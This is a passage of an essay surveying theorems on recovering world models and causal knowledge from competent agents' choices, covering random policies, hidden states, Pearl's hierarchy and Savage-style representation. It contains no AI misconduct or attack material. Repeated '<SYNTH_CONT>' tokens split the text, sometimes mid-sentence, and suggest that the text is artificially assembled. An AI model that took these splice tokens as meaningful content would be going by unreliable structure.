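The agent has to favour the better bet whenever F is larger than this limit, which is 0.714 for δ = 0.3. In our earlier example with ten presses of the reset button, the better bet's chance of winning is below the limit only at k = 2 and k = 3, so the agent may start to favour the low bet at k = 2, 3 or 4. A deterministic agent could start to favour it at the same values of k with δ = 0.5.

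The general bound for n attempts is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but L grows without limit as δ approaches one half. For p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.074, versus 0.048 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a fast method that uses random trials needs simpler mathematics than the deterministic one. An agent can likewise use randomness to avoid finding out exactly which option is better.

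We also need to know the probabilities behind the agent's choices. If we can only watch it choose, we have to ask each question many times to estimate them.

Nayebi's theorem about average failure rates, which we used in the last section, also allows random policies. His proof rests on a simple identity:

failure rate = (probability of the worse bet) × (difference between the two chances of winning) / (the better chance).

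To estimate p, we add up the probabilities with which the agent takes the high bet at every threshold from 0 to n, subtract one half and divide by n. For the coin-tosser, this gives 0.5 for every transition, as it should for an agent that knows nothing.

He also proves that even a perfect agent need not know the answers to some counterfactual questions. Suppose a light comes on half the time whichever of two buttons we press. A hidden coin toss might decide whether the light comes on, with the buttons doing nothing, or it might decide which button turns it on. If we press the left button and the light comes on, it would also have come on with the right button in the first case but not in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent can win as many bets as possible without knowing whether the light would have come on with the other button.

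### Bets that join only two sequences

The original bets on n attempts join 2ⁿ sequences with "or", which is 1,024 sequences for ten attempts and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Cifuentes calls the number of joined sequences a goal's width and needs only goals of width 2 if the policy is deterministic.

In each of these goals, the agent chooses between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. An optimal agent bets on the successes if pʳ is larger than (1 − p)ˢ. Taking logarithms, this means that r/s is smaller than

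α = log(1 − p)/log p.

We fix s = n and raise r until the agent changes its bet, which gives us α to within 1/n. In our earlier example with n = 50 and p = 0.3, the agent changed its bet between r = 14 and r = 15, so α is between 0.28 and 0.30, and p is between 0.292 and 0.302. When p is small, a small error in α causes an error in p roughly log(1/p) times as large, so the guaranteed error is proportional to (log n)/n rather than 1/n. For a deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks at the same rate, though the proof uses longer runs.

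These goals are much simpler, but a low failure rate on them is still a strong assumption because bets on long runs are very sensitive to small mistakes about p.

They also reveal less about rare events. Suppose one press in a hundred starts a fire. By our calculation, an optimal agent prefers "no fire in n presses" to "a fire on the first press" until n reaches 459. For any smaller n, Cifuentes's method estimates the chance of fire as zero. With the original bets, the agent would have to bet on at least one fire once n reached 69.

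### States that the agent cannot see

In the original proof, the robot steers back to the faulty machine after every attempt. It may not be able to if it can't tell where it is. Cifuentes gives an example with two places that look the same, where the robot has to take a different action in each to get out. A robot that always does the same thing in places that look the same never escapes, but one that acts at random eventually does.

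Acting at random is also enough for the bets. A robot can reach any state from any other and has no deadline, so even if it wanders blindly, it will eventually stand at the faulty machine and press the button as many times as the bet requires. Each press works with probability p, so the blind robot is as likely to win as one that sees everything. The bound for random policies therefore still holds, and we recover the true transition probabilities between hidden states even if every state looks the same to the agent.

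This is possible because the goals are about the hidden states, so a robot can win its bet without ever finding out that it has won. Its only real decision is which bet to place, and for this it has to know p. If the goals were about observations and every state produced the same observation, all policies would do equally well and we could learn nothing from them. Cifuentes also warns that the result may fail if the agent is penalized for taking longer, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. It is also hard to see how an agent could learn to place these bets by trial and error alone, since someone who can see the hidden states would have to tell it whether it had won.

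Goyal and Yadav recover a different model, which predicts the agent's observations. Their agent has to be optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals, and the environment has to restart from time to time. What the agent should expect next can depend on everything it has seen so far, so repeating a question requires the same history to occur again, which can take a very long time. A history of ten observations, each with a probability of one half, recurs on average once in 1,024 restarts. They therefore also accept histories that lead to nearly the same belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given what the agent has seen. This adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples.

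Nayebi also gives up trying to recover the hidden transition probabilities, since different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. His agent bets on the outcomes of tests. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and the kind of observations that might follow, such as a display showing an error after a button is pressed twice. The agent only announces its bet, and the environment then carries out the actions. Because no one has to return to an earlier state, these results don't need the assumption that every state can be reached from every other.

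As with the bets on transitions, an agent with a low average failure rate must usually be right about tests with fairly predictable outcomes.

But even a perfect record on such bets doesn't determine the probabilities. In a simplified version of Nayebi's counterexample, a sealed machine is sound with probability either 0.6 or 0.9. Its display will show 0 forever if it is sound and 1 forever if it isn't. For every possible bet on the display, the best choice is the same whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. The same problem arose with the man who was only offered rain tickets at one price.

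The solution is also the same. For each test, we let the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and we vary that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the share of them that the agent turns down is our estimate of the test's probability. The mean squared error is at most

2 × (average failure rate) + 1/(4K²).

For an optimal agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. With an average failure rate of 0.01, the limit rises to 0.15, because small misjudgements barely lower the agent's chance of winning. An agent that overestimates a probability by 0.1 chooses wrongly only when the lottery's chance falls between the true probability and the estimate. Averaged over all the lotteries, this lowers its chance of winning by about 0.005.

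If the predictions for a small set of tests determine all other predictions by linear formulas, Nayebi can also recover the rule by which each action and observation changes the predictions. Otherwise we have to ask about every test separately.

### What the agent has to remember

When the current observation doesn't show everything that matters, the agent needs a memory. Suppose a robot comes to a machine that looks the same whether or not someone has refuelled it. The machine will start with probability 0.75 if the robot saw the refuelling, and 0.25 if it saw none. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both. Betting that the machine will start is the better choice in one case and the worse choice in the other, and tossing a coin is no better. By the identity above, the robot's failure rate averages one third over the two cases. Any robot with a lower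 average must remember whether it saw the refuelling.

Nayebi proves more generally that if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets with clear odds, an agent that doesn't distinguish them in memory incurs at least a fixed loss. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem used a similar argument, but for regulators that play every game optimally, whereas Nayebi's agent can make mistakes and choose at random. The agent's memory only needs to distinguish histories that lead to different confident bets, so it doesn't have to store a belief state.

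Several corollaries follow from this:

- If the tests fall into separate groups, the memory has to keep the distinctions that matter for each group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't mean that the agent has separate physical modules.
- If the environment has several regimes that call for opposite bets on the same test, the memory has to keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares this to the role of emotions in animals, while making no claim about experience.
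- If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and neither remembers more than it needs, their memories match up to a relabelling. Real agents may well remember more than they need, so this doesn't imply that any two capable agents will represent the world in the same way.

These results are less surprising than the goal theorem because the tasks are predictions, and an agent that bets well on what will happen must have some way of predicting it. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. His results and Cifuentes's are purely mathematical, and both still assume a finite number of states, so they don't cover a robot arm whose joints can be at any angle.

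### Agents that are good at only some tasks

An agent may be very capable with some actions but not others. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of the goal theorem for this case. An affordance is a combination of a state and an action that has its intended result there. For example, picking up a block is afforded when the robot's hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room. If the agent plans well over its afforded actions, we can recover a partial world model from its policy, which gives the transition probabilities for those actions but not for the others.

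The agent also doesn't have to succeed at every task. Its chance of success can be up to ζ below the best achievable chance, and with probability up to δ on any given task it can do even worse. For tasks of depth n, the error is then at most

½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) + ε,

except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in nε if δ is below one half. For n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the chance of an error above 0.105 is at most 3%.

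However, the proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. This is doubtful, because a real agent's mistakes often have a common cause. If a robot believes that a button works half the time when it works 30% of the time, it will get many neighbouring bets wrong. The assumption also excludes the last section's agent, which was wrong about every bet on 4% of the transitions.

Khetarpal and colleagues also show that a partial model makes planning faster. If each state has 20 possible actions but only 3 are useful, the number of five-step plans falls from 3.2 million to 243. They add a method that sometimes tries the other actions, in case a necessary one was left out, and they bound the overhead this adds.

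An experiment tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A large language model predicted the results of actions for a search procedure. One version searched over all actions, and the other searched only those the language model had first listed as possible. With three blocks, the full search never found a rewarding state within its budget, while the restricted search led to a solution in five steps on average. With seven blocks, the average reward was −0.84 for the full search and 0.21 for the restricted one. These are averages over only four runs, and with three blocks the restricted search needed slightly more calls to the language model (43 instead of 40). The results support the claim about planning but don't test the recovery theorem, because no one computed a model from an agent's choices.

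The table lists what each extension drops and what we can still recover.

| Result | Assumption dropped | What we can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | The decision doesn't change the environment | The causal model, given the immediate effects of the decision |
| Cifuentes, random policies | The policy is deterministic | Transition probabilities, if the failure rate is below one half |
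| Cifuentes, width-2 goals | The agent is competent at goals that join many sequences | Transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes, hidden states | The agent sees the state | Transition probabilities between hidden states, if the goals refer to those states |
| Goyal and Yadav | The agent sees the state | A model that predicts observations, if the environment restarts |
| Nayebi, visible states | The policy is deterministic and competent at every goal | Transition probabilities, with a bound on the average error |
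| Nayebi, hidden states | The agent sees the state | Probabilities of future observations, and distinctions that the memory must keep |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | The agent is competent with every action | Transition probabilities for afforded actions |

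## Which abilities require causal knowledge

The theorem about agents that pursue many goals recovers transition probabilities, which describe what the agent's actions do. The theorem about agents that adapt to shifts recovers a causal graph, which also describes what would happen if someone else changed one variable. Transition probabilities may not be enough to predict the effects of such a change when parts of the environment affect each other within a single time step.

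Suppose a maintenance robot checks a pump and a tank once an hour. X is 1 if the pump is running, and Y is 1 if the pressure in the tank is high. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. So the two matching outcomes (both 1 or both 0) each have probability 0.45, and the two mismatches each have probability 0.05. For simplicity, assume that these probabilities don't depend on the previous hour or on anything the robot does.

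The pump may raise the pressure (X → Y), or a sensor may turn on the pump when the pressure is high (Y → X). Both explanations fit, since either way the probability that both variables are 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But if an engineer switches the pump on by hand, the probability of high pressure is 0.9 under X → Y and stays at 0.5 under Y → X, because overriding the sensor does not change the pressure.

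A robot that only pursues goals in this plant doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because both explanations imply the same transition probabilities. Those probabilities determine the robot's chance of achieving any sequence of sub-goals.

Suppose the pressure gauge is now covered and the robot must decide whether to report high pressure. A report earns 1 point if the pressure is high and loses 2 if it isn't. In normal conditions, the robot should send a report whenever the pump is running, which gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average. If someone forces the pump on, a report still gains an average of 0.7 points under X → Y but loses 0.5 under Y → X. To decide well after this intervention, the robot has to know which way the arrow points.

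### New environments and new goals

Richens and colleagues use a two-variable case like this to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. This is true if we compare the complete models. We can work out the transition probabilities from a causal model of how each time step produces the next, but we can't always work out the causal arrows from the transition probabilities.

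The shift theorem covers only variables that affect the payoff or the agent's observations, while the goal theorem covers every transition in the environment. A robot that earns points only for reports about pressure needn't know how often the corridor lamp fails, but one that is competent at every goal must. The original shift theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions don't change the relevant part of the environment, so it can't show that the agent knows the effects of decisions that do change it. The agents in the two theorems may therefore each know things that the other doesn't.

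The comparison also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose we give the robot a switch that holds the pump on for the next hour. The transition probabilities for this action include the chance of high pressure with the pump held on, which is 0.9 if the pump raises the pressure and 0.5 if it doesn't. We can recover this probability with the usual bets. Over ten attempts, an optimal robot changes its bet at 9 in the first case and at 5 in the second. With this one extra action, even a robot that only pursues goals has to know the direction of the arrow.

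Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities contain some causal information, but leave open how much of it an agent needs for its goals. Nayebi explains that these probabilities give the effect of the agent's own interventions, do(a), on the next state. In general, they don't identify causal relations between parts of the state at the same time. The extra knowledge that adaptation requires is therefore about interventions that the agent can't make itself but someone else might. If the agent had an action for every such intervention, its transition probabilities would already contain this knowledge.

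We think the length of a time step also matters. If the robot checked the plant every second, it might see the pump start before the pressure rose. The pump's effect on the pressure would then be a transition from one step to the next, and a robot competent at goals on that timescale would have to know about it.

We also need to know which variable an action intervenes on. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines a simple rule that counts an action as a certain intervention if it produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention. Suppose we believe that the pump raises the pressure, but when the robot uses the pump's switch, the pressure is high only half the time. Under this rule, we can keep our model and conclude that the switch turns on the pump and also sets the pressure at random. No experiment could then prove us wrong. To learn the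 direction of the arrow, we need independent grounds for thinking that the switch acts only on the pump. In the shift theorem, this information is given, because each shift comes with a list of the variables it changes.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) combines the two abilities. Its agent must pursue many goals in many environments without being told which one it is in. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that is nearly optimal in both must have something in memory that distinguishes them in that state. For example, suppose the robot might be in a plant where the pump raises the pressure or in one where a sensor controls the pump. If someone locks the pump on and covers the gauge, the robot should report high pressure in the first plant but not the second. It can do this only if it remembers something from earlier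 that indicates which plant it is in.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy with three layers. The first layer is observation, which covers what we can infer about one fact from another. The second is intervention, which covers what would happen if we did something. The third is counterfactuals, which cover what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

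*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the three layers lead to very different impressions of a drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest.

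| Layer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | How many of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, compared with 32% of those who didn't take it |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, compared with 40% if no one did |
| Counterfactual | Of those who died without the drug, how many would have survived with it? | 2.2% |

The drug kills more people than it saves, but it looks good in the records because most of the patients who get it are resistant. To answer the counterfactual question, we can consider 10,000 patients. Of these, 4,830 go without the drug and die, including 105 resistant patients whom the drug would have saved.

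Bareinboim and colleagues prove in the same work that for almost all causal systems, the answers at one layer don't determine all the answers at the layer above. This result is called the causal hierarchy theorem. We saw an example with observation and intervention, when we couldn't tell the direction of the arrow from the records of the pump and the tank. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" expresses the same idea.

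The drug example also shows that knowing the effects of interventions isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose a randomized trial records only who took the drug and who survived, and the survival rates are 25% with the drug and 40% without. In the example, the drug saves 7.5% of all patients and kills 22.5%, but the trial would have the same result if the drug saved no one and killed 15%. A larger trial couldn't distinguish these cases, because we never see the same patient both with and without the drug.

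As in the shift theorem, "almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a version of the theorem with a different definition of rarity, which implies that no statistical test could confirm that a system is one of the exceptions. Data can therefore never confirm an assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments, though they may refute it. For example, if we assume that the drug never kills anyone who would have survived without it, we can work out from a trial how many patients it saves. Survival rates of 25% with the drug and 40% without would refute this assumption, but the reverse wouldn't prove it.

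### Are causal facts just more probabilities?

Mohseni (2025), in *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, disputes that Bareinboim and colleagues have shown that causal claims can't be reduced to claims about probability. He offers a general way to translate statements about interventions into purely probabilistic ones, and a theorem about causal learning in the style of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti had shown that someone who thinks the order of the results in an endless series of coin tosses doesn't affect their probability must bet as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) also argues that we don't need a separate framework for causation.

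Our own pump example gives a simple idea of how a translation might work. We add a variable H, which is 1 if someone has set the pump by hand. The effect of switching the pump on is then an ordinary conditional probability, P(Y = 1 | X = 1, H = 1), which is 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the direction of the arrow.

This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem. The probabilities of X and Y alone still don't determine the causal direction, and the larger set of probabilities does so only because it includes cases where someone intervened. The robot needs this extra information to adapt, whether we call it causal or probabilistic.

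### What good decisions reveal

Richens and Everitt use the hierarchy to describe their result. The answers to a finite number of questions about interventions are enough to find the best policy after a shift, so the optimal policies for all shifts can't contain more information than the hierarchy's middle layer. The shift theorem shows that these policies determine the result of every intervention on the variables that affect the payoff, so they contain everything in the middle layer at least for those variables.

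They also explain why the hierarchy theorem doesn't already imply this. That theorem shows that an agent can't answer every question about interventions from observations alone, but the agent might have been able to decide well without answering all of them. Agents also don't have to rely on observation, since they can act and see what happens.

Even a perfectly robust agent needn't know the answers to counterfactual questions. The causal Bayesian network we recover from its policies isn't always enough to answer them. As the note *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains, we can compute counterfactuals only if we have structural equations, or know some of their properties. These equations give the exact value of each variable once we fix its causes and any background factors, such as a patient's natural resistance.

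Even a better proof couldn't extend the theorem to counterfactuals, because the expected payoff of a policy after a shift depends only on the effects of interventions. Two sets of structural equations that predict the same effects for every intervention also imply the same best policies, so an agent can be optimal without knowing which set is true. For example, suppose treatment and survival are the only variables, and a drug might save 7.5% of patients or none. If both possibilities give the same survival rate with the drug and the same rate without it, a doctor who wants as many patients as possible to survive doesn't need to know which is true. Nayebi's example of the light with two buttons shows the same limit for agents that pursue goals.

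Richens and colleagues suggest that agents may have their own version of Pearl's hierarchy, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. So far, the theorems link pursuing goals to knowing the effects of the agent's own actions, and they link adaptation to knowing the effects of interventions in general. None of them shows that an ability requires counterfactual knowledge.

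### Causal beliefs in preferences

We can learn about someone's counterfactual beliefs by asking about more than his best decisions. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) consider a decision maker who ranks all possible interventions, including conditional ones such as "if inflation is high, raise the interest rate". They prove that his ranking satisfies five axioms if and only if it orders interventions by expected utility under some set of structural equations, some probability distribution over the background factors and some utility function.

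Some of the axioms are about causation. One requires that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, and another rules out causal loops. A third requires the decision maker to be certain of the equations, so that he is unsure only about the background factors.

In the proof, causal beliefs are inferred from indifference. Suppose a central banker, in some fully described situation, is indifferent between raising the interest rate and raising it while also forcing unemployment to 6%. He must then believe that raising the rate will bring unemployment to 6% anyway.

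But he might also be indifferent because he doesn't care whether unemployment is 5% or 6%, and then we can't tell which he expects. Halpern and Piermont prove that the ranking determines the causal model uniquely if and only if there is always exactly one value for which he is indifferent in this way. Similarly, we learn nothing from the shift theorem about variables that don't affect the agent's choices.

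A ranking of plans can reveal more than a set of policies because each plan's condition describes the situation before the intervention, while the background factors stay the same afterwards. The ranking therefore includes plans such as "if the patient went without the drug and died, make it so that he took the drug". No one can carry out this plan, but someone can still prefer it to doing nothing, and how much they value it depends on their answer to the counterfactual question in the table. The theorem's assumptions therefore contain counterfactual information, as its conclusion does.

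Halpern and Piermont cover only single decisions and leave sequences of interventions for later work. Their theorem also recovers what the decision maker believes, which may be false. The banker could be quite wrong about unemployment and still satisfy all five axioms. In the DeepMind theorems, the agent must succeed in the real environment, so the model we recover from its choices must be approximately true.

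## Whether the agent itself has the model

Suppose three robots work in the same building and always make the same choices. All three bet optimally on the reset button that works 30% of the time.

- The first robot looks up every choice in a list that an engineer wrote for it.
- The second learned by trial and error. For each goal and situation, it stores a score for each action, which estimates its chance of achieving the goal if it takes that action. It always takes the action with the highest score.
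- The third stores the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and uses these probabilities to plan.

The recovery procedure returns the same transition probabilities for all three robots, because it uses only their choices. The goal theorem therefore proves that a competent agent's policy determines a model of its environment. It doesn't prove that anything inside the agent represents this model, or that the agent uses it to plan. The first robot's list contains choices but no probabilities. The second robot stores some probabilities. For example, its score for betting that the button will work on a single press is 0.3, which is the transition probability, but it never uses this number to predict what will happen next. Only the third robot plans with its model. The shift theorem has the same limit, because it also uses only the agent's choices.

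Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They say they have proved the existence of "a world model encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", and make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their paper was titled *General agents need world models* in the proceedings of a 2025 machine learning conference, and they changed "need" to "contain" in another version. "Need" might suggest that an agent must consult a model to choose well, but the first robot chooses well without doing so. "Contain" is better, as long as it means only that we can work out the model from the policy. In the same sense, a booklet of tide times contains information about the moon, though nothing in it represents the moon. In many harbours, high tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, and doubling this gives the time the moon takes to return to the same part of the sky.

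The blog post that criticised the policy oracle in the shift theorem also objects to the term "world model". It argues that an agent has a world model only if its thinking uses a distinct part that stands in for the world, and that a theorem about behaviour can't establish this. We think this is a fair criticism of the term but not of the theorem. To find out whether an agent represents or uses a model, researchers have to look inside it, as the Othello experimenters did.

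An agent can also have a model that its policy doesn't reveal. Someone may know the rules of chess and still lose every game. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good model might plan so badly that it fails their test of competence, in which case their procedure could miss the model.

### A table of answers

The first robot's list would be too long to store if it had a separate answer for every goal. Even in an environment with two states and two actions, we can write down more than 10⁶⁰⁰ goals of depth 2, though many of them mean the same thing.

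But the proof uses far fewer goals. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, we could recover a rough model from 4,000 bets of ten attempts each. To handle these bets, a lookup table needs 4,000 answers and about 100 directions for getting from one state to another. This would fit in a booklet, so a lookup table could easily pass the test.

One reply is that the list of 4,000 answers must contain information about the environment, because the chance of getting them all right by tossing a coin is about 1 in 10¹²⁰⁴. Whoever wrote the list must have had that information. This makes luck an implausible explanation for the robot's success, but it doesn't show that the robot itself learned anything, since the engineer may have done all the learning.

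Another reply is that a robot with a small memory can't store a separate answer to every question. By our own calculation, the booklet's 4,000 answers take up 4,000 bits but can be shortened to 1,600. For each transition, an optimal robot takes the high bet up to some switching point and the low bet from then on, so we can replace its ten answers with the switching point, a number from 0 to 10. Each of the 400 switching points needs only four bits. A robot with 2,000 bits of memory for its bets would have to store them in some shortened form like this. Dividing each switching point by ten gives the transition probability to within a tenth, so the shortened list is a rough world model.

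This reply also depends on memory being limited. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* concedes that we can imagine an infinite table with the right response to every situation, but argues that real machine learning models have finite memories and finite training sets. The limit on training matters because even an agent with room for a table has to learn its entries. If it has trained on only a few goals, it has to work out what to do for the rest.

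The agent may be able to do this without a model. The post argues that responding to a new situation as one learned to respond to similar ones fails when a small set of examples isn't enough to interpolate the best choices. The argument therefore assumes that the agent's tasks are of this kind, which isn't always true. Suppose a robot has learned to take the high bet at k = 1 and the low bet at k = 4. It can infer the right bet at every other threshold except 2 and 3, because the low bet only gets easier to win as k rises. In our example with ten presses, a robot with δ = 0.5 is allowed to take either bet at 2 and 3, so those two learned examples are all it needs for bets on this button.

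Even if we assume that the agent has limited memory and training, we don't know how it stores the information. It could scramble the 400 numbers so that no part of its memory corresponds to any one transition.

Nayebi comes closer to a theorem about the inside of the agent. He points out that the classical results on hidden states show only that one can build an optimal controller from beliefs about those states, not that every good controller has such beliefs. His own theorems show that the agent's memory must differ after histories that call for opposite, confident bets. However, a robot that recorded everything it saw and drew no conclusions would also meet this requirement. To exclude such a robot, we again need a limit on memory, like the one in Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem. Nayebi's and Wentworth's results also concern what an agent remembers of its recent observations,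 rather than what it learned in training about how the environment works.

### How much the recovery procedure does

We might object that the recovery procedure creates the model, by combining the agent's answers to thousands of questions into something that wasn't in the agent before. The answers would still determine the model, just as the number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, 89 and 97, even though we have to do some work to find them.

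The procedure can't create information about the environment, because it never observes the environment. Richens and colleagues contrast their procedure, which doesn't learn from examples that people have labelled, with the probes that researchers train to read a neural network's internal activity. A probe usually does learn from such examples, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe, or both.

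The procedure in the goal theorem also does very little computing. It finds the threshold at which the agent changes its bet and divides by the number of attempts, which anyone could do by hand. The objection is stronger against the shift theorem, where we have to work back from the payoff through a series of probability tables. A doctor's painkiller prescriptions may contain enough information to work out whether one disease causes another, but no one could tell just by reading them.

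Most of the questions are also hypothetical, because a real robot will only ever receive a few of these goals and may never have processed the others. We don't think this matters much in itself, since a calculator can multiply two numbers even if no one has ever entered them.

But the calculator works out its answers from information it already contains. A robot that knew nothing might experiment each time we asked a question. Its answers would be right, but the information would come from the environment, much as Brooks recommended. The goal theorem excludes this because the robot has to commit to an answer with its first action, before it sees any results. The definition of a policy oracle allows it, so Richens and Everitt focus on agents that adapt without retraining.

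### Where the variables come from

In the shift theorem, we begin with a list of variables, and in the goal theorem, the goals refer to states that we have defined. The blog post objects that a world model should have its own ontology, meaning its own way of dividing the world into things and properties. In its example, we question a person or a language model about health using two lists of variables. One includes sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, and the other includes dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. The procedure would return a different causal graph for each list, and it would be misleading to call either graph the agent's world model.

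The post concludes that the procedure identifies only which causal relations the agent's behaviour implies between the variables we chose. It describes this as a very good result in its own right.

The two graphs can both be accurate, like a road map and a rail map of the same city. If the agent adapts well to shifts in both sets of variables, its policy contains the information in both graphs. But the agent itself may not use either set of variables. Suppose a robot tracks only the angle of a door's hinge, and we ask it to bet on whether the door will be open or shut. It can win by treating any angle above ten degrees as open. We would then recover a two-state model of the door from its bets, while the robot's own model, if it has one, is about angles.

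Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to recover a model of how the environment behaves, not the model the agent uses to produce its actions. Nayebi's tests for hidden states are somewhat closer to the agent's point of view because they refer to what the agent observes, but someone still has to choose the tests.

The shift theorem also assumes that the agent is given a description of each shift. One of the paper's authors agreed in a comment on the blog post that this is unnatural. Richens and Everitt note that the theorem also applies to an agent that infers the shift from its observations, as long as it does well using what it infers.

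We think this objection has little bearing on whether the agent has a model. Telling an agent what has changed doesn't tell it what will follow from the change. For example, a doctor may hear that everyone on a ward has had an injection that causes fever. To conclude that fever is no longer a sign of infection there, the doctor has to know something about how infection and fever are related.

### Whether the theorems assume their conclusion

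Someone who can say, for every k, whether a button is more likely than not to work more than k times in 100 presses knows the button's reliability to within about a hundredth. An agent that is competent at every goal must be able to answer these questions, so we might object that the goal theorem assumes the knowledge it is supposed to derive. Cifuentes makes the related point that these goals require an agent to judge which of two events is more likely, not to move around intelligently.

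General agents don't perform equally well at every task, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) defines competence separately for each transition, using only goals about that transition. If a robot is good at bets on the reset button but bad at bets on the lift, the guarantee covers only the button. The paper also looks for accurate models in agents with low failure rates on fairly short goals, instead of letting the depth of the goals grow without limit. These assumptions are more realistic, but they make the circularity easier to see, because there isn't much difference between betting well on a button and knowing how reliable it is.

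Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often alter what seems to be a network's model and check that the network's behaviour changes to match. In a footnote, Richens and colleagues argue that this check is circular because it presupposes an agent that behaves well under interventions, which is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model". One could make the same objection to the shift theorem, which also assumes such an agent.

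However, the premises of any valid proof imply its conclusion. A proof can still support its conclusion if we could have reason to accept the premises first. Here we could, because we can measure how often an agent succeeds without knowing how it works internally. Richens and colleagues argue that an assumption about competence is easier to defend than an assumption that agents have models.

Competence also doesn't always require a model. The policies of agents that look one step ahead or maximise a single reward can reveal very little about the transition probabilities. So the theorem isn't true by definition. It shows that competence at deep enough goals does require a model, even when the agent performs very poorly at them.

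The shift theorem is less open to the objection. It assumes that a doctor prescribes painkillers well under many conditions, and concludes that his policy is enough to work out whether one unobserved disease causes another. Showing that the assumption implies this conclusion took a long proof.

We think the objection does succeed against a common summary of the goal theorem, that any generally capable agent has a world model. People usually call an agent generally capable if it can do many useful things, and no one has proved that such an agent must also be good at these bets. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient. If someone found such a set among the tasks people actually give robots, the objection would be much weaker.

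### Beliefs that fit and beliefs that are true

A much older way to infer someone's beliefs from their choices comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954, he considered a person who ranks all possible acts, where an act is anything whose outcome depends on the state of the world, such as buying a rain ticket. He assumed that the ranking satisfies certain axioms, including that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C, and that if two acts have the same outcome when it rains, their preference between them depends only on what happens when it doesn't. Savage proved that such a person acts as if they had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and always preferred the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once we choose a zero and a unit.

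Savage's theorem doesn't establish whether the agent's beliefs are true. Suppose a man in the desert will pay any price below 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If his other choices are equally consistent, the theorem implies that he acts as if the chance of rain were 0.9. It actually rains there one day in a hundred, so if he pays 0.85 for a ticket, he loses 0.84 on average without violating any of the axioms.

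The DeepMind theorems require success rather than consistency, so they don't apply to this man, whose regret is too high. Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a policy that picks every action with equal probability. We may be able to find beliefs and utilities that fit this policy, but an agent doesn't need to learn anything about the world to act at random.

Savage's theorem also requires a ranking of all the acts, while a policy shows only which action the agent likes best. Representation theorems like his usually deal with single decisions, and the goal theorem's result about one-step agents suggests that in such cases we can learn little about the environment from success alone.

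Virgo and colleagues' theorem about successful regulators is closer to Savage's in that the beliefs are part of an observer's interpretation. This lets them ascribe models even to the many systems in artificial life research that work without any apparent model.

None of these theorems shows that the agent calculates with the probabilities we attribute to it. The blog post makes a comparison with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, in which the probabilities are given and we work out only the utilities. Someone whose bets satisfy the axioms of that theorem acts as if maximising expected utility, but needn't have a utility function in their head.

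### Recovering mistaken beliefs

Richens and colleagues describe a version of the goal theorem that recovers what an agent believes rather than what is true. It changes one assumption, so that the agent does well by the standards of its own model. If that model were correct, the agent's chance of achieving each goal would be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The same proof works, but the procedure now returns the probabilities in the agent's model, with the same kind of bound on the error.

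Suppose a robot believes that the reset button works 60% of the time, although it really works 30% of the time. We ask it about ten presses. Given its belief, the chance of at most 5 successes is 0.37 and the chance of at most 6 is 0.62, so it switches to the low bet at k = 6. Dividing 6 by 10 gives 0.6, the success rate the robot believes.

We could learn almost nothing about this robot from the original theorem. At k = 5, the robot takes the high bet, which really wins 4.7% of the time, while the low bet wins 95.3%. Its failure rate on this bet is therefore 0.95, at which the theorem guarantees only that our estimate is within 0.65 of the truth.

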